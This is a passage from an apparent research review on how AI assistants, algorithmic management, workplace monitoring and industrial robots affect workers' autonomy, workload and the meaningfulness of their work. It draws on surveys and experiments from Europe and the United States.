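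Other clinical AI gives doctors something extra to check without taking over a chore such as paperwork. In a German study in Gong and colleagues' review, radiologists using AI that marked suspicious areas on prostate scans took 23.1 minutes per case, compared with 15.7 without it, and reported no less mental work. In an American emergency department, a system that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, raised clinicians' workload scores from 43 to 57. These systems may still be worth having if they save lives, and doctors might find meaning in that.

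Gong and colleagues rate the evidence that scribes reduce mental workload as moderately certain, and the evidence on burnout as weak. Across three studies, exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points, but one of the three tested a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages rather than a scribe. They calculate that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a large improvement to a slight worsening. Most participants were volunteers, and few studies lasted longer than three months.

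### When assistants increase the work

Some people who use AI end up doing more work. Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Is Increasing Workload, Not Reducing It*, spent April to December 2025 studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

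Employees took on tasks that other people used to do. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers did engineering work. Many also sent the AI requests during lunch or just before leaving their desks, so it could work while they were away. This felt more like chatting than working, but some later noticed that their breaks no longer refreshed them. Employees also worked on more tasks at once, for example by writing code by hand while AI wrote another version.

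People found the new tasks rewarding and felt that they could do more. But when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. In an interview with Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, Ye called this contrast the most surprising finding. It also suggests that a survey's results could depend on its timing and wording. People might report that AI had improved their work when asked about the last hour, but the opposite when asked about their job.

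The effects on the five job characteristics are just as mixed. A designer who learns to build what they design gains skill variety and task identity, along with the pleasure of making something new. But engineers got more work, because they had to check, correct and finish the code their colleagues had produced with AI, and coach those colleagues.

Extra work can gradually reduce workers' autonomy even when no manager orders it. When enough people work faster, that speed becomes the standard and anyone who keeps to the old pace looks slow, so the choice to do more is no longer entirely free. One engineer had expected AI to allow shorter hours but concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more."

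Ranganathan and Ye did not measure meaning or compare the company with a similar one that did not use AI. A growing technology firm may get busier for reasons other than AI, and its staff may be keener on new tools than most people. The study shows how AI can intensify work, but not how often it does.

Its results seem to contradict the Microsoft trial, in which Copilot reduced email outside working hours, but the tasks and tools differed. The amount of email a person has to answer depends mostly on what other people send, so someone who answers faster finishes earlier. Software work has no such limit, because there is always another feature to build. Copilot helped with existing tasks, while by 2025 people could ask AI to build things they had never tried to build themselves.

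### Why occupations differ

Ghosh and colleagues' interviews help explain why the same kind of tool could please one group and worry another. In early 2024 they interviewed eight people in information technology, eight restaurant workers and eight doctors. They asked each person about their current job, then about a future in which they worked with an AI of their choosing. Only the technology workers already used AI every day, so most answers are predictions. They are better evidence of what each group values and fears losing than of what AI will do.

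The technology workers valued difficult problems. Six of the eight expected their work to stay stimulating or become more so, because AI would take over the monotonous parts. Five thought they would work fewer hours, though others suspected that new tasks would fill the time, as happened at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied.

All the doctors expected less stress, but half expected to lose some autonomy if AI made decisions for them, and half expected less credit. One explained that a doctor earns respect by remembering small details about a patient that others have missed. If AI reminds every doctor of them, patients will benefit, but "the respect will be nothing great". An AI scribe hardly threatens this source of pride, but an AI that diagnoses patients would, so the scribe trials are weak evidence of how doctors would feel if AI took over more of the medicine.

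The eight restaurant workers found meaning mainly in the people they met. Five thought their jobs would remain meaningful because they would still serve customers. Six expected their hours to stay the course they were on, since those depend on when people want dinner. But five thought they would talk less with colleagues because there would be fewer of them. One said that the point of working together was to talk and laugh, and that a machine couldn't do either. All eight also expected people to respect them more for being able to work with AI, but that advantage could easily disappear once everybody works with it.

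The paper's summary makes some groups sound more pessimistic than they were. When some members of a group expected no change and the rest expected a decline, Ghosh and colleagues counted the whole group as expecting a decline. Doctors therefore appear to expect a worse public image, although six of the eight expected it to stay the same.

### When workers gained and when they lost

Workers gained most clearly when AI removed an obstacle to the work they cared about. Doctors with AI scribes could listen without typing, and new customer-service staff could give a good answer before the customer lost patience. In both cases a person still dealt with the patient or customer, and AI seems to have improved that contact.

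Workers lost out when AI gave them more to check, as with the radiologists and the engineers who repaired their colleagues' code, or when faster work led to more work. They could also lose out by giving up easy tasks that had given them a rest. To identify these cases, an employer has to know not only which tasks people find dull, but also how those tasks affect the rest of the day and what will replace them.

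Having a choice about using AI probably helped, but it didn't always protect people. Office workers could ignore Copilot, and doctors could leave the scribe off, as they did in most visits in Lukac and colleagues' trial. Employees at the technology company could also ignore AI, but they still ended up with more work. These studies also provide little evidence about people whose employers require them to use AI, who might react worse to the same tools.

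The grant writer at the hospital charity could gain or lose from a tool much like the doctors' scribe. If AI took notes during the interviews with nurses, the writer could listen more closely and would still work out the argument and write the application. But there is nearly always another funder to apply to, and if the charity used the tool as a reason to ask for twice as many applications, the writer would have to hurry through the interviews.

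## When software assigns, monitors and rates the work

A manager at the charity would decide whether to double the grant writer's workload. Software can make that kind of decision too, and it can also record how fast people work and score the result. Nurski and Hoffmann write in *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs* that such algorithmic management affects workers' autonomy, use of skills and workload. Workers usually can't ignore a system that manages them the way office workers could ignore Copilot.

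Much of this software uses no AI. A program that fills a weekly rota using fixed rules counts as algorithmic management, so surveys on the subject cover much more than AI.

### A shift in a warehouse

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked about 15 uses of algorithmic management in its survey for *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The table groups these uses by function and lists the typical input data, the resulting decisions and the job characteristics most likely to change.

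| Function | Uses on the OECD's list | Data in | Decision out | Job characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Scheduling work, allocating activities, assigning clients, giving task instructions | Orders, forecasts, staff availability | Who does what, when and how | Autonomy, skill variety, task identity |
| Monitoring | Tracking completed work, working time, speed, location, the content or tone of calls and emails, fatigue, and health and safety | Scans, door cards, cameras, recordings, sensors | A record or an alert | Feedback, autonomy |
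| Evaluation | Setting targets, rewarding good work, sanctioning poor work, keeping a leaderboard | Monitoring records, customer ratings | A target, rank, bonus or warning | Feedback, autonomy |

A hypothetical warehouse picker collects medical supplies for hospitals. Until last year, pickers took a hospital's order from a rack, planned a route through the shelves and packed the whole order themselves. A supervisor arranged the shifts and walked round to check on everyone.

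The new system predicts the next day's orders, compares them with the available staff and gives the picker a shift from six until two. At six, a handheld scanner shows the first shelf and the quickest way there. The system splits each hospital's order among several people to save walking. The picker no longer chooses how to do the work, doesn't need to know the building as well and never sees a complete order, so autonomy, skill variety and task identity fall. Task significance is unchanged because the hospitals still get their supplies, though the picker may think about them less often.

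Each scan records a time and place. The picker gets faster feedback than before, because the scanner shows the current pace, but it only covers speed. Someone who packed a whole order could also see that everything was in the box. Sensors also sound an alarm when a forklift comes too close, which the picker may well appreciate.

The picker's target is 60 items an hour, or 420 in seven hours of picking. After spending 20 minutes helping a new colleague find a mislabelled box, the picker finishes with 400, which is 95 percent of the target. If the software automatically warns everyone below 97 percent, the picker has a reason not to help next time. A supervisor who had seen the incident would probably have overlooked the shortfall, but the record shows only 20 minutes without a scan. Because support from colleagues is so strongly linked to meaning, a target that discourages helping could do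 more harm than losing the choice of route.

### What managers and workers report

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of software tools that assign, monitor or rate work. In the United States, 90 percent said their firm had at least one, compared with an average of 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. American firms also used far more of the tools, and over three-quarters of U.S. managers reported ten or more.

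In the four European countries, 69 percent of firms had tools to instruct workers and 67 percent had tools to monitor them, but only 35 percent had tools to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23 percent of firms used software to reward good performance and 14 percent used it to sanction poor performance.

Workers report much less algorithmic management. For its AIM-WORK survey, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre interviewed 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries by telephone in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for employees.

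| What employees said a digital system did | Share |
|---|---|
| Recorded their working hours | 37% |
| Recorded when they entered, left or moved around | 36% |
| Allocated their shifts or hours | 24% |
| Allocated their tasks | 21% |
| Monitored their calls or emails | 12% |
| Ranked them against colleagues | 12% |
| Gave instructions they had to follow | 10% |
| Could cancel shifts after a low score | 7% |
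| Set the speed of their work | 5% |

The two surveys asked different things. The managers' survey counted a firm if it used any of the tools on anyone, even just to record hours. AIM-WORK asked workers about their own workplaces, asked about monitoring separately, and counted management as automatic only if it involved little or no human input. In Germany, 78 percent of firms had at least one tool, while 23 percent of employees said that a system allocated their hours. Both figures can be right if, for example, software drafts a rota and a manager approves it. The manager may report using the tool while the staff think the manager wrote the rota. Workers may also be unaware of some monitoring.

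The workers' answers are the better guide to how software affects the meaningfulness of work, because a tool changes someone's job only if the employer uses it on that job. Their answers suggest that software schedules the work of many Europeans but sets the pace for few.

Control is much tighter in online platform work, where people find and do paid tasks through a website or app. In a survey described in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of these workers reported constant time tracking, two-thirds said the platform monitored their communications, and half said it monitored their screens. But platform work of all kinds makes up only 2 to 5 percent of EU employment, according to Eurofound, so most people who work under algorithmic management have ordinary employers. Among employees, those who use only a phone or tablet at work come closest to platform conditions. They reported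 an average of 1.6 of the eight management practices in AIM-WORK, compared with just under one among all employees.

### Autonomy and stress in Europe

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that, in offices, employers that monitor computers, calls or internet use often also rate staff automatically. In transport and manufacturing, employers that track people with cameras, sensors or vehicle trackers often also direct their work automatically. A small group of workers is subject to all four practices.

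The table compares these groups with employees who use digital tools but experience little or none of this. The differences are in standard deviations and are adjusted for country, sector, occupation, income, age and several other characteristics.

| Combination of practices | Share of workers | Autonomy | Flexible hours | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of computer activity and automatic evaluation | 9% | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.10 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
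| Physical monitoring and automatic direction | 7% | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.08 |
| All four | 2% | −0.30 | −0.17 | +0.18 |

Autonomy here means choice over the order, method and speed of tasks. Office workers whose software monitors and rates them have about as much autonomy as other office workers. Those subject to all four practices report clearly less autonomy and more stress.

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the same survey to examine individual practices, and found that lost discretion was most strongly linked to software that directs how people do tasks or how fast they work. The link was also stronger when people worked under several practices at once. For the warehouse picker, the route and the target probably matter more than the automatic rota, since a supervisor set the shifts before the software did.

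These results don't prove that the software reduced autonomy, because employers may install it mostly in jobs they already controlled tightly. People who use no digital tools at work also had 0.17 standard deviations less autonomy than the comparison group, a bigger gap than for workers under physical monitoring and automatic direction. Even with all the adjustments, the analysis explained only about 3 percent of the differences in autonomy between workers, so other features of a job matter far more.

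AIM-WORK did not measure whether work felt meaningful, but the earlier European data allow a rough guess. In those data, workers who scored ten points lower on autonomy, on a 100-point scale, scored about 1.3 points lower on meaning on average. If one standard deviation of autonomy is about 30 points, workers under all four practices have about 9 points less autonomy, which would correspond to about 1.2 points less meaning. That is a small difference for the most heavily managed 2 percent of workers. But the guess leaves out any harm from stress or feeling watched, and an average can hide severe losses for some workers.

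It also leaves out relationships. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found no clear link between these practices and how much people communicated with coworkers or bosses. This is mildly reassuring, but people can talk as much as before and still help each other less, as the picker might after a warning.

### Human and algorithmic supervisors compared

Experiments can show whether people react to the software itself or to the strict jobs in which employers tend to use it. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults to rate how satisfied an imaginary 40-year-old assembly-line worker was likely to be, and how meaningful and socially useful the worker would find the job. They then read that the factory was introducing continuous safety monitoring, which would detect faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue,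 and recommend action such as taking a break. Nikolova randomly varied whether trained supervisors, AI, or both together would do the monitoring. Respondents then rated the job again.

Compared with human supervision, monitoring by AI alone lowered expected satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations and expected meaning by 0.11. The mixed system lowered them by 0.12 and 0.11. The drop in expected meaning is little more than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Respondents thought AI would protect workers about as well as supervisors would, but they rated both AI systems about 0.4 standard deviations lower on respect for dignity and privacy. They did not think the worker should earn more to make up for it.

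Nikolova had expected the mixed system to do better because it kept the human contact that helps make work meaningful. It didn't, so the presence of AI seems to have mattered more than the absence of a person. Noticing that someone looks tired can seem caring when a supervisor does it but like surveillance when a camera does. That would fit the results on dignity, though the experiment can't show that concern about dignity caused the fall in meaning.

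The respondents were also guessing how somebody else would feel. Their average age was about 55, and only about half had jobs. They thought the worker would find the job less socially useful under AI, although the factory still made the same products, so some may have disliked the idea and rated everything lower. Someone who had worked with the system for a year and seen it prevent an accident might answer differently. Because every version included continuous monitoring, the experiment doesn't show that AI monitoring is worse than no monitoring.

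In one experiment in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), 117 participants on a video call thought up attractions for a theme park. The researchers told some of them that an AI was monitoring and evaluating them, and the rest that a research assistant was. Both groups got a written message that they weren't producing enough ideas. The "AI" was only an account that the researchers had set up, so the groups differed mainly in who or what they believed was monitoring them.

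Participants who believed an AI was watching them rated their autonomy at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 in the other group. They also produced fewer ideas when they worked alone, averaging 6.2 instead of 7.7. The loss of autonomy did not explain the drop in output, so something else about the AI must have caused it. Schlund and Zitek argue that people expect an algorithm to miss the context of what they do. In an earlier version of the experiment, one participant complained that the AI "went off" while people were just trying to think.

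In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. The company did this either to evaluate them or to give them feedback that would help them improve. The table shows how much autonomy they expected to feel, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Purpose of the analysis | An algorithm analyses the calls | A person analyses the calls |
|---|---|---|
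| Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Feedback for improvement | 3.18 | 3.03 |

People expected less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person only when the company used it to evaluate them. The small difference in the algorithm's favour in the second row could be chance. For people whose calls the algorithm analysed, changing the purpose from evaluation raised expected autonomy by 0.69 points, about twice the difference between the algorithm and a person when the purpose was evaluation.

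This would be harder for a real employer than for the researchers, who only had to describe the purpose to participants with no reason to doubt them. A sales agent whose company keeps the recordings knows that a new manager could use them for discipline next year. The experiments also lasted minutes or used imagined scenarios, and they measured autonomy rather than meaning. They are good evidence that people initially feel more constrained by an algorithm that judges them, but weaker evidence of how people would feel after a year.

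### Why the same system affects workers differently

Algorithmic management gives some managers more autonomy. In the OECD survey, 60 percent of managers who used it said it improved their decisions, partly by giving them more information and more freedom to decide. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) also reports that it often made them more satisfied with their jobs. A warehouse supervisor can now see everybody's pace and move people between aisles without asking anyone, but the pickers have fewer decisions left to make. A company that asked only its managers would miss that loss and could sincerely conclude that the system had made jobs better.

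The same software can affect workers differently, depending largely on what it replaces. Suppose a delivery firm gives two drivers an app that plans their routes. A new driver who used to phone the office for directions can now work alone, and so gains autonomy. A driver with 20 years' experience, who used to plan the day around school traffic and customers' habits, no longer gets to make that decision or use that hard-won knowledge.

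The experienced driver loses much less if the firm allows drivers to ignore the app, because the driver can then follow its route on unfamiliar streets and choose their own elsewhere. But drivers aren't really free to ignore the app if every detour lowers their score and the score affects next month's shifts, even if the firm calls the route a suggestion.

A score matters more when a worker's job is insecure. Union Syndicale's *Job Quality and Digitalisation* argues that digital technology may divide the workforce, benefiting secure workers and restricting insecure ones. A driver with a permanent contract can stop to help an elderly customer and accept a bad rating for the day, but one whose next shift depends on the rating may not be able to take that risk, even though helping may be the most meaningful part of the job.

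It also matters whether workers can see the reasons for a decision. If the picker's screen shows that a 20-minute gap caused the warning, the picker can explain the gap to a supervisor. If it shows only a score, all the picker can do is work faster. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) argues that judging work out of context is a key reason why people who do small online jobs accept, change or resist surveillance. Only about half of the AIM-WORK respondents said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring. Managers can't always explain decisions either, since 27 percent of those who used these tools said they couldn't follow the software's logic.

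Surveys in individual countries also suggest that employers can avoid some of the harm. FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties, published a Norwegian survey that linked algorithmic management to less autonomy, heavier workloads, lower motivation and more stress, but found that these effects depended on workplace conditions. In its Finnish survey, only a minority were happy with how their employer communicated, and only a minority thought they had a say in how it used algorithms.

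Differences between countries are even larger. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found the link between these systems and worse jobs almost entirely in central and eastern Europe. In western EU countries, job quality was generally no worse under these systems. The losses of autonomy in the EU-wide table may therefore mostly reflect the east, where the most heavily managed workers are also more common.

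Mariscal de Gante Martin and colleagues credit labour market institutions with protecting western workers. Germany fits this explanation. It has a large manufacturing sector, but relatively few of its workers face both physical monitoring and automatic direction, and its works councils, which give employees a say in company decisions, have limited such systems. But employers in eastern and western Europe may also use different systems. About half of employees in Romania and Bulgaria said that cameras monitored their work, compared with 5 percent in Germany. The comparison can't separate the effect of institutions from differences in what employers install, though institutions may partly explain those differences too. It shows that algorithmic management doesn't always go with worse jobs.

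### Consistency, safety and favouritism

Supporters of algorithmic management argue that human managers are often worse. A supervisor may give the best shifts to friends, forget who did well, or fail to notice that someone is exhausted. Software, they say, applies the same rules to everyone, keeps complete records and can monitor for hazards all day.

The evidence that these systems make work safer is promising but incomplete. Nikolova describes systems that detect hazardous gases, faulty equipment and fatigue, including some problems that people may miss. *The Algorithmic Workplace* (Social Europe, 2025), by three researchers who worked on AIM-WORK, reports that in recent case studies algorithmic management often reduced physical risks but could increase psychological ones. In the OECD survey, more than a quarter of the managers who used such tools worried that the tools didn't protect workers'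 physical and mental health well enough. An employer could keep much of the benefit by using safety data only for safety. Otherwise, it could also use data from a fatigue sensor as evidence that someone is too slow.

Managers disagree about whether the software reduces favouritism. American managers commonly thought that it made their decisions less biased, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to think that it made no difference or increased bias. These opinions are weak evidence because managers who play favourites may not realise it. The workers they treat badly would be better able to judge. Software can also repeat old favouritism if the employer feeds it a biased supervisor's past ratings.

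Consistent rules can also be unfair, because they treat a picker who stopped to help a colleague the same as one who stopped to look at a phone. People can correct such mistakes only if they have the authority to do so. The managers' most common concern, which 28 percent raised, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. If the supervisor blames the system and the software company blames the warehouse's settings, the picker has nobody to appeal to.

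Managers can still support workers when software runs the work. About a third of managers in the OECD survey said the software had increased their need for social skills such as empathy and active listening. If the system saves the warehouse supervisor two hours a day on rotas, the supervisor could spend that time with the pickers, finding out why someone fell behind and teaching new staff. Pickers might then get more support than before, even with less control over their routes. The warehouse could instead use the saved time to give each supervisor twice as many pickers.

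Hemmer and colleagues' findings suggest that being assigned tasks by software need not feel degrading. When the system shares out freezer work equally, a picker whom the old supervisor disliked and always sent to the freezer aisle may feel respected for the first time. But a colleague with a bad back, whom the supervisor had quietly kept out of the freezer, may feel disrespected.

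## What surveys of whole workforces show

If AI makes work more or less meaningful for large numbers of people, the change should eventually show up in surveys of whole workforces. These surveys include people who would never volunteer for a trial and people who hardly use AI. But few of them have questions about meaning. Most cover job satisfaction or engagement, which are only loosely related to it.

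### Industrial robots in Europe

The longest-running survey evidence is on industrial robots, which weld, paint and pack in factories. Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023), in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, combined surveys of workers from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with figures on robots per 10,000 workers in 14 industries and 20 countries. They estimate that doubling robot use lowers the meaningfulness of work by 0.9 percent and autonomy by 1 percent. Workers' sense of competence and connection to others also seemed to fall, but less consistently.

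Comparing industries that have many robots with those that have few could mislead, because robots are easiest to install where the work is already repetitive, and that work might feel less meaningful even without robots. Nikolova and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many robots an industry buys but can't affect workers' feelings in any other way.

Suppose robots become cheaper worldwide, and robot use therefore rises by 50 percent more in industries with a lot of heavy lifting than in other industries. If meaning then falls by 0.45 percent more in the heavy-lifting industries, doubling robot use lowers meaning by 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 percent. This estimate is based only on the extra robots that firms bought because of the lower price, not on those they bought for reasons connected with their staff. It would be wrong if heavy-lifting industries also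 changed in some other way at the same time, such as by cutting breaks.

The effect is small even over long periods. Robot use rose by an average of 389 percent between 2005 and 2020, which is a little over two doublings and corresponds to a loss of meaning of about 2 percent. Nikolova and colleagues also give a larger example, in which the food and drink industry catches up with car manufacturing and its robot use rises 7.5-fold. That is just under three doublings, so at 0.9 percent per doubling the loss would be about 2.6 percent. They instead put it at 6.8 percent, which is roughly 7.5 times 0.9.

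Only workers with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, while people who worked with computers kept theirs, perhaps because they controlled the machines. Meaning fell by similar amounts whatever people's tasks, skills or education. Since workers who kept their autonomy also lost meaning, lost autonomy can't be the only reason robots make work less meaningful.

The data can't identify the other reasons, because they describe industries rather than workplaces. They assign an accountant at a car company the same exposure to robots as someone on the assembly line. If only a fifth of an industry's workers were affected, their loss would be five times the industry average. Some of the loss may also come from firms without robots. Several studies that Nikolova and colleagues review found that firms with robots tend to grow while their competitors shed staff, and people at a shrinking firm may well find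 their work less worthwhile.

Robots are also a poor guide to AI that writes and analyses, because the two do different tasks for different people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compared 505 occupations using a survey by the pay-data company Payscale. Occupations that looked easy to automate in 2013 scored lower on satisfaction and meaning. Those more exposed to newer AI, by a 2023 measure, scored slightly higher. The study compared different occupations and did not follow any of them over time, so it doesn't show that AI improved them.

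### AI users in Germany, Finland and Denmark

In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova and colleagues summarise a 2025 study of German workers by Giuntella and colleagues. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI were generally no more or less satisfied with their jobs and lives than others, and may have been more satisfied with their health. People who said they worked directly with AI reported slightly lower wellbeing.

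The Finnish evidence is more detailed. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) used a 2023 survey of 5,742 employees by the national statistics office, with funding from the government agency Business Finland. About 9 percent worked with AI themselves, and another 19 percent were at workplaces that used it. The table compares both groups with employees at workplaces without AI. Satisfaction is rated from 1 to 5, and the engagement score combines three questions about feeling enthusiastic, energetic and happily absorbed at work. The adjusted figures account for differences in occupation, education, health, industry and several other factors.

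| Difference from workplaces without AI | Satisfaction, unadjusted | Satisfaction, adjusted | Engagement, unadjusted | Engagement, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works with AI personally | +0.13 | +0.05 (could be chance) | +0.22 | +0.10 |
| Only the workplace uses AI | +0.10 | +0.03 (could be chance) | +0.12 | +0.04 (could be chance) |

Much of the apparent benefit of AI disappears after the adjustment, because managers and professionals use it most and tend to have better jobs anyway. Bryson and colleagues warn that with so few AI users, they could have missed a real link between AI use and satisfaction. But the margin of error around the 0.05 estimate runs only from about 0.04 standard deviations less satisfaction to 0.17 more. If the adjustment made the groups comparable, AI did not make its Finnish users much less satisfied on average.

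The 99 people who said it was "totally true" that AI was essential to their work were the most engaged, scoring 0.36 standard deviations higher than employees who didn't use AI. This could mean that AI makes work more absorbing, or that enthusiastic people find more uses for AI. In either case, the result doesn't show whether they thought the work was worthwhile.

The effects of AI aren't much larger outside Finland, which weakens Bryson and colleagues' suggestion that the country's strong unions, high trust and generous safety net may soften both the good and the bad effects. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* found that employed Americans who used AI for more kinds of tasks in 2026 were slightly more satisfied with their lives, by about 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the number of tasks. In *Equal Provision, Unequal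 Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in the 27 EU countries, the link was weakly negative. The results may differ partly because the European study counted software that manages workers, through automated tracking and task allocation, while the American one counted tasks for which people used AI themselves.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, such as teaching, journalism and software development. Two years after ChatGPT came out, using chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings or hours, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

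The work itself had changed more. About 17 percent of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, such as reviewing AI output, compared with 8 percent of users whose employers did nothing. Chatbots had also created new tasks for some people who had never used one. Of the users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. The grant writer at the hospital charity, whose working day changes while the salary and hours stay the same, fits this pattern.

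Danish users also reported more benefits, including greater job satisfaction, when their employers encouraged them to use chatbots. Encouragement may help people find good uses for the tools. Employers who encourage chatbot use may also be better employers in general, and their staff may feel obliged to report benefits. The survey did not establish whether the new tasks felt more or less meaningful than the old ones.

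### How much of the working week involves AI

These averages are much smaller than some experimental effects. In Lee and Yin's study, for example, people who copied from AI found their tasks nearly 10 percent less meaningful. Both results can be right, partly because most people don't use AI for much of their work.

Many workers have tried AI on the job, but they often use it only occasionally. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) describes a European Central Bank survey in 11 euro-area countries, where the share of workers using AI at work rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), only 24 percent of people who use AI at work had used it every day in the previous week, and 30 percent had not used it at all.

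Hours are a better measure for this purpose. Nikolova and colleagues cite surveys from early 2026 by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues, in which 43 percent of American workers used generative AI at work. It accounted for only 5.2 percent of all working hours in the United States, and between 1.5 and 2.8 percent in the European countries surveyed. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI saved 2.3 percent of working hours in the United States and 1.4 percent in Europe, counting both users and non-users.

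Suppose that working with AI makes an activity feel 0.3 standard deviations less meaningful and leaves the rest of the job unchanged. If people spend 5 percent of their time working with AI, the average loss is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 standard deviations. The table repeats the calculation for people who use AI more. The last column shows roughly how many people a researcher would need in each of two otherwise similar groups, one with AI and one without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss.

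| Who | Share of time with AI | Average loss | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American workers | 5% | 0.015 SD | 70,000 |
| Americans who use AI at work | 12% | 0.036 SD | 12,000 |
| Someone who uses it half the time | 50% | 0.15 SD | 700 |

The 12 percent is the 5.2 percent of hours divided by the 43 percent of workers who use AI. The Finnish survey could reliably detect a difference in satisfaction between AI users and others only if it was at least about 0.15 standard deviations, ten times the loss in the first row. The Danish survey was large enough to detect the difference in the second row, but it didn't measure meaning, and users and non-users differed in other ways.

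The calculation assumes that the loss stays within the time people spend using AI, which might not be true. In Lee and Yin's experiment, people who had copied from AI also found a second task less meaningful, even though they wrote it alone. A small share of the week can also matter a lot, as the grant writer's hours with the nurses might.

If the loss grows with use, it should be easiest to find among the people who use AI most. In Finland, the heaviest users were the most engaged. There were only 99 of them, and engagement differs from meaning, so this isn't decisive, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that every small average effect hides a large harm. AI may have had little effect on most people's jobs so far.

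### What averages can hide

An average near zero can also come from gains and losses that cancel out. If AI makes work 0.2 standard deviations more meaningful for 40 people in a hundred and 0.2 less meaningful for another 40, the average doesn't change, even though the meaningfulness of work has changed for 80 people. This is plausible because, in the field studies of assistants, doctors with AI scribes seem to have gained, while engineers who had to repair their colleagues' code seem to have lost.

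People within a single workforce can differ just as much in how they use AI. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, workers used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid 5 percent. This looks like the passive use that reduced meaning in experiments, although a worker may reasonably leave a good summary unchanged. AI rarely did most or all of a task, so people who accepted its output may still have done most of the work themselves. One in five respondents said AI now handled something they used to pass to a coworker or contractor. Some of them now wait less, while others have less contact with people they liked.

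People who dislike what AI does to their job may leave it. Suppose an agency has ten translators who rate their work 8 out of 10. After the agency introduces AI, five of them lower their rating to 6, so the average falls to 7. Three of those five then leave, and the agency replaces them with people who like working with AI and rate the job 8. The average rises to 7.6, and a survey of only the translators employed at the end would miss most of the loss. A national survey might reach the three who left, but it would count them in their new occupations.

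Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than comparable non-users to have changed occupation since chatbots arrived. Many moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, so they were probably not trying to avoid AI. But moves into or out of such occupations make it harder to compare occupations before and after chatbots arrived.

Studies that measure AI exposure instead of actual use can also underestimate the effect of using AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that exposure explains only some of the differences in who uses generative AI. Even among people who do very similar work, fewer than half usually use it. Suppose 40 percent of people in exposed occupations use AI, compared with 15 percent in other occupations. A study comparing the two groups would find only a quarter of the effect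 on a typical user, even if the groups were otherwise identical, because their rates of use differ by only 25 percentage points.

The robot study measured meaning but not individual use, and the Finnish and Danish studies did the reverse. Better surveys would cover both by recording how many hours people use AI, what they use it for, and whether their work feels worthwhile. They would also keep following people who change jobs.

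### The fall in American engagement

The polling company Gallup defines engaged employees as those involved in and enthusiastic about their work and workplace. According to *U.S. employee engagement falls to 29%, lowest since 2011, Gallup finds* (2026), 29 percent of American employees were engaged in the third quarter of 2026, down from 31 percent in the second. Gallup surveyed 21,648 adults in August, with a margin of error of about one point, so the fall is probably real.

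Some news coverage closely linked low engagement to AI. The headline of *US workers are less engaged at their jobs than ever* (Moore, 2026) also includes the phrase "many are blaming AI". But the AI figures in Gallup's release come from comparing groups of employees, not from asking people what they blame. Engagement was also lower, at 26 percent, when Gallup started measuring it in 2000 (TechSpot, *Americans are losing enthusiasm for their jobs*, 2026).

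The timing doesn't fit well with AI as the main cause. Engagement peaked at 36 percent in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and had fallen to 31 percent by 2024. It then stayed there until the middle of 2026, while AI use at work spread quickly. Gallup's earlier research attributed the decline to rapid organisational change, the difficulties of remote and hybrid work, new expectations from customers and employees, and poor performance management. AI might contribute to the organisational change, but mergers and cost cuts do too.

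In the first half of 2026, employees at organisations that had adopted AI were six points more engaged than employees elsewhere, according to Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates*. Gallup cautions that this may reflect which industries adopt AI, such as technology and finance. Within these organisations, people who used AI at least weekly were eight points more engaged than those who used it less often. Gallup treats this second gap as clearer evidence that AI use itself matters, but, as with the Finnish result, engaged employees may be more willing to try new tools.

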